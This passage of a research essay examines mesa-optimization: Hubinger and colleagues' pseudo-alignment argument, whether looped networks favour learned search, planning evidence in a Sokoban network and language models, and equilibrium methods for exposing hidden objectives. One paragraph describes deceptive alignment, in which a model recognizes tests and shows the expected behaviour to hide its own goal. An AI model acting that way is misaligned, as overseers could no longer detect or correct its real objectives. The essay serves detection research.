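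The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the designer, not the cap, searched for a good shape. Similarly, training can give an image classifier a low error without the classifier searching for anything.

The worry has four steps:

1. Training produces a network that searches internally, whether or not its developers wanted one.
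2. An objective inside the network guides the search.
3. That objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not everywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment.
4. In a new situation, the network skilfully pursues the wrong objective. The danger is greatest if its objective and its search extend to the real world.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate pseudo-alignment with an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and both objectives earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red object, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate efficiently to the object instead of the door.

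### Four processes called optimization

Moving to a fixed point counts as optimization only in the weakest sense. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) cites Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even if disturbed on the way. Any looped model does this within its activations if it has a stable fixed point that it reaches from a wide range of starting states. But *Searching for Search* points out that an image classifier also maps a huge variety of pictures to a few answers, and few people would worry about that.

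A network that lowers an energy has something closer to an objective. It is debatable whether the network searches, since gradient descent improves a single state and does not compare several candidates. A layer can also follow the gradient of an energy without computing its value.

Fitting the examples in a prompt comes closer to mesa-optimization, because the loss measures how well an implicit rule predicts data. The networks in the previous section show a harmless form of pseudo-alignment. Their internal loss counted all neighbouring tokens as examples, which matched the task in training but not on ordinary regression prompts. The mismatch was harmless because the loss concerned only the numbers in the prompt.

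The fourth sense is choosing actions by their consequences. Such a system predicts what would happen under several plans and picks one that leads to an outcome it scores highly. The table compares the four senses.

| Process | Internal search | Objective | Possible mismatch with training | Concerns the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a fixed point | No | Not necessarily | Only if there is an objective | No |
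| Lowering an energy | Only in a loose sense | A function of the activations | Yes | Only if the activations stand for outside events |
| Fitting prompt examples | In a loose sense, over implicit rules | Prediction error on the examples | Yes | No |
| Choosing actions by consequences | Yes | A score for outcomes | Yes | Yes, if the outcomes lie there |

Evidence for the claim in one row is therefore not evidence for the claim in the next. For example, the convergence of a looped language model does not establish even the first step of the worry about mesa-optimizers.

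### Why a loop might favour internal search

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training would favour an internal search. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of strategies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits whenever the network runs, and it divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

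(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks, so a search that works in every situation becomes more valuable than separate preparation for each.

Weight tying could reduce the number of bits needed to learn search. Suppose one step of search takes 40 bits to learn and supplies 2 bits each time it runs. Ten steps in separate layers need 400 bits and supply 20, which is worthwhile only if N is above 20. A loop learns the step once, for 40 bits, and runs it ten times, which is worthwhile if N is above 2. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the step is equally useful each time it runs.

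Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing among the constraints that push training towards simple solutions. They expect this to favour search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of memorized responses. They also expect recurrence and memory to favour search by giving the network more time to compute, and they expect a penalty on running time to discourage it. A looped transformer has few weights and a long running time, so these arguments suggest that its design especially favours internal search.

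NicholasKees and janus argue that if a search has to evaluate candidates at several points, an ordinary transformer must learn the evaluation separately in each layer that uses it, because its layers don't share weights.

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* uses this to argue that most current models are unlikely to contain mesa-optimizers. An organism uses the same gene countless times in its life, so a single mutation can create a repeating process. In a network without a loop, many layers would have to arrive at the same procedure independently, which the post considers an unlikely coincidence. It explicitly excludes architectures with loops from this argument.

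### Replies to the argument

Each layer of an ordinary transformer reuses the same weights for every token, but it processes the tokens in parallel, so it cannot feed a result back into itself. Ten successive steps still need ten layers, or must be spread over several tokens.

However, those ten layers may not have to learn much. As the previous section showed, an attention layer needs only simple weights to take a gradient step. Each step also reduces the error on its own, so training can reinforce one layer's step before any other layer has learned to take one.

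*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* objects that such results come from simplified transformers and very specific problems. This is only partly right, because von Oswald and colleagues also found signs of the algorithm in standard transformers with several layers, though still on synthetic sequences. The objection is stronger against learned tree search, which explores many branching plans. A layer that scores plans is useless until another layer proposes some, so training is less likely to start building either.

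Language models also have an outer loop. To write each token, the model runs all its layers again with its earlier output as part of the input. It can list several options in text, assess them and choose one, using the same weights throughout. A model that writes out its reasoning therefore doesn't need a loop inside the network to carry out a long search. For safety, the main difference between a written search and one inside the network is that people can read the text.

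Learned search may not look like a textbook algorithm. NicholasKees and janus note that chess masters remember boards by grouping pieces into familiar units, and that they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network might similarly search over threats or other constraints instead of complete moves. Researchers who look for a list of candidate moves would then miss the search. A transformer might also rely on many heuristics that involve no search.

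Weight tying does not rule out a collection of unrelated heuristics, because a wide enough weight-tied network can imitate any stack of different layers. A looped model could therefore apply one heuristic in its first iteration and an unrelated one in its second.

The link between simplicity and search is disputed. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that the link is much weaker when a program must use a fixed amount of computation and training does not strongly favour short descriptions. A looped transformer with a set number of iterations uses a fixed amount of computation, but its shared weights impose a shorter description, so the objection applies to it less fully.

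Hubinger (evhub, 2019) argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that simplicity continues to matter as networks grow. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones often generalize better, which he took as a sign that training finds simpler solutions in them. In a comment on the post, John Maxwell objected that a "simple" function can mean either a smooth one, whose output changes gradually, or one with a short description. A random walk can be smooth and still need a long description. If training favours smoothness, the fact that a search algorithm has a short description is no reason to expect training to produce one. Maxwell added that he was less confident this applied to recurrent networks.

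Weight tying makes a repeated search easier to learn, but the network still needs a task that rewards searching. Researchers could test how much this difference matters by training looped and ordinary networks on the same planning problems and looking for search in both.

### Optimizers that designers build in

If search at run time is as useful as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, we would expect designers to build it in deliberately, and they often do. By 2019, the best programs for Go, chess and shogi combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had written. Among the models in earlier sections, MesaNet solves a regression problem inside each layer, and *Energy-Based Reasoners* uses gradient descent on a learned energy.

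These designs support the claim that optimization at run time improves performance. They may also make an unplanned optimizer less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that when designers program more optimization explicitly, a network gains less by learning to optimize implicitly. Researchers also know where a built-in optimizer is and which algorithm it runs.

Designers who build an optimizer into a network know that it is there, but they know less about what it optimizes. In MesaNet, the formula for the loss is fixed, but training determines the keys and values that enter it. In an energy-based model, training determines the energy function itself. A deep equilibrium model has a built-in solver, but the equation it solves need not come from any objective. Hubinger and colleagues warn that even an objective learned directly from rewards remains uncertain in situations unlike the training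 data. A built-in optimizer also doesn't prevent the rest of the network from learning another one.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's algorithm from its weights.

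Although the network is not a transformer, its structure resembles a looped one. Three convolutional layers with a memory run three times for every move, using the same weights and receiving the encoded picture of the level each time. The memory carries over from one move to the next. The network learned through reinforcement learning from rewards alone, without a built-in planner or a model of the game's rules. Giving it extra time by showing it the first picture ten times before it moves raises the share of levels it solves by 4.7%.

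Each layer's state consists of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the grid. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels store the plan directly. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, the network intends to push a box right when the box is there. The network builds its plan as follows:

- The encoded picture activates channels next to the boxes and the targets, which creates short pieces of path.
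- Learned weights extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these values back along a path that leads nowhere and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over.
- When two directions compete at the same square, each inhibits the other until the stronger one wins.

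Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying paths. Erasing these channels' state from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the state of the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. When they matched the number of channels by erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, the share fell by 41.3%. Directly editing the channels for box and agent movements redirected the agent to an alternative move in 88.1% of cases.

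In a level with two equally good paths, removing the weights that make the two directions inhibit each other left both paths active. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. Four other networks trained from different random starts had the same kinds of weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent, and that its learned values differ slightly from its reward. In training, each move loses 0.1 points, so shorter solutions earn more. The path channels do not represent this penalty. The network usually takes short paths only because a short path grows from box to target in fewer iterations and so wins out over longer ones. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

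The case for an internal search is strong, since the network builds alternative paths, rejects some and selects one before acting. The case for an explicit objective is weaker. Path activations resemble a score for each move, but the network's preferences also depend on how fast paths grow, which is not part of any score. Under a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network clearly meets the search condition but only partly meets the objective condition. The mismatch between its preferences and the reward is harmless, but it shows how preferences can match the reward in ordinary levels without representing it.

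### Looking ahead in chess and language models

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a network that plays chess well without built-in search would probably have to learn something like search. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess network. Look-ahead is weaker than tree search, because a network can represent a likely future move without comparing it with alternatives.

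Research on planning in language models has concentrated on rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model could choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it starts the next line, or wait until it reaches the last word. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses early. Representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "habit".

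Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this into a general test. They look for an internal feature (a direction in the activations) that promotes a particular word later in the text, then suppress that feature early on. The model counts as planning if the suppression changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word altogether.

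Google's Gemma-2-2B completed the same rhyme with "habit" but failed this test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with cues about sound and theme. The model sometimes did plan on short programming tasks. In one, it had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the final 2 was already influencing the output when the model opened the first bracket. Suppressing this feature made the model write a different program, which failed the tests. The model improvised on other tasks, and even at neighbouring tokens within one task.

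Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of different sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger ones, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. To test whether the models use this information, they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in all the other models, which kept attending to the rhyming word in the first line.

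In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads carry most of it. Transferring only what these heads copied from the other poem's rhyming word changed the rhyme 57% of the time. The estimates are rough because they rest on five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%.

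Most of the larger models contained information about the coming rhyme at a place where they did not use it. A probe could likewise find unused information about a goal, so any search for hidden goals that relies on probing would also need to replace that information and check whether the model's behavior changes.

Gemma-3-27B commits to a future word even though it has no loop between tokens, so a network can do this without weight tying. Committing to a word is only a small part of the worry about mesa-optimizers. Haiku had two rhymes active at once, which suggests that it chose between candidates, but a model can pass Nainani and colleagues' test without considering alternatives. All these targets are also only a few words ahead. The Sokoban network, which has a loop, searches more fully. This fits the argument from weight tying but barely tests it, because the Sokoban network also differs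 in its task, its training and how easily researchers can read its state.

### Why convergence does not reveal a goal

Could the tools of equilibrium analysis, such as Jacobians and fixed-point errors, expose a misaligned objective? A simplified version of the maze with the red door shows the difficulty. Let d be the position of the door, r the position of a red object, and h the place where the network plans to go. One network updates its plan by

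h_next = ½h + ½d

and another by

h_next = ½h + ½r.

In training, the door is always the red object, so d = r and the two networks behave identically. In a new maze where the door is not the red object, one network settles on the door and the other on the red object. The first network's update is a gradient step on the energy ½(h − d)², and the second's is a gradient step on ½(h − r)². Both updates have a Jacobian of ½, so they pass the symmetry test and halve the distance to their fixed points at every iteration. Measuring stability therefore cannot distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one.

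Knowing the energy would not be enough to predict the agent's behaviour either. If the output layers steered the agent away from h instead of towards it, the behaviour would reverse, but the energy and the fixed point would stay the same. To relate an energy defined on activations to the outside world, we also need to know how the network forms those activations and what it does with them.

Many looped models may have no energy function. The spirals in HRM, for instance, rule out plain gradient descent on any single function of its state. A planner can still have a goal without one. The Sokoban network's preference for short paths comes partly from the timing of its updates, so someone looking only for a function that falls at every step could miss that preference.

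A goal may also extend over many tokens. A looped language model converges separately at each token, if it converges at all, while a plan to achieve something in the world could take thousands of tokens. The model's state could converge at every one of them while it carries out such a plan. Conversely, a model with a harmless goal may oscillate or otherwise fail to converge.

### Comparing attractors across situations

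Equilibrium analysis is more useful for studying how a fixed point depends on the input. In the maze example, changing d moves only the first network's fixed point, and changing r moves only the second's. Researchers could look for this difference in two ways.

Researchers could build new situations in which the possible objectives favour different actions, such as a maze with a blue door, and see where the state settles. This is close to an ordinary behavioural test, but restarting the loop from different states could also uncover attractors that the model reaches only occasionally, some of which might correspond to plans it seldom carries out.

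Researchers could also compute the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the input, (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x. For the first network, the derivative is 1 with respect to d and 0 with respect to r, and the values are reversed for the second. This distinguishes the networks even in a training maze where the door is red. In a real network, they would first have to find the input directions that represent "door" and "red", and the derivative describes only the effect of small changes.

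The time a model takes to settle on a plan might reveal its objective. When two plans inhibit each other, as in the Sokoban network, a small advantage for one grows with each iteration. If the advantage doubles each time, an initial lead of 0.1 takes four iterations to exceed 1, and a lead of 0.001 takes ten. The slowest decisions would therefore be between plans that the model scores almost equally. Researchers could vary the plans and record the settling times to find which features of a plan the model trades off against each other.

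None of these comparisons would reliably detect a model that hides its objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves as if it shared the training objective because doing so serves its own objective. If such a model recognized a test, it might settle on the expected plan in every situation the researchers tried. Derivatives would help only if the hidden objective affected the state during the test.

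Researchers have already compared attractors for other purposes. Anil and colleagues restarted models from different states to measure path independence, and *Equilibrium Reasoners* did so to find correct answers. Both used puzzles with known answers, so neither had to infer a model's objective. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to doing that when they made the Sokoban agent take a longer path, but they used detailed knowledge of the weights to design the experiment.

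The same network would make a good test of the attractor methods, because researchers already know one of its hidden preferences. They could show it the same level repeatedly until its plan settled, vary the lengths and shapes of two competing paths, and infer what it prefers from only the settled plans and settling times. If the methods did not reveal that the network favours whichever path connects first, researchers would have little reason to trust them on a language model whose objectives are unknown.
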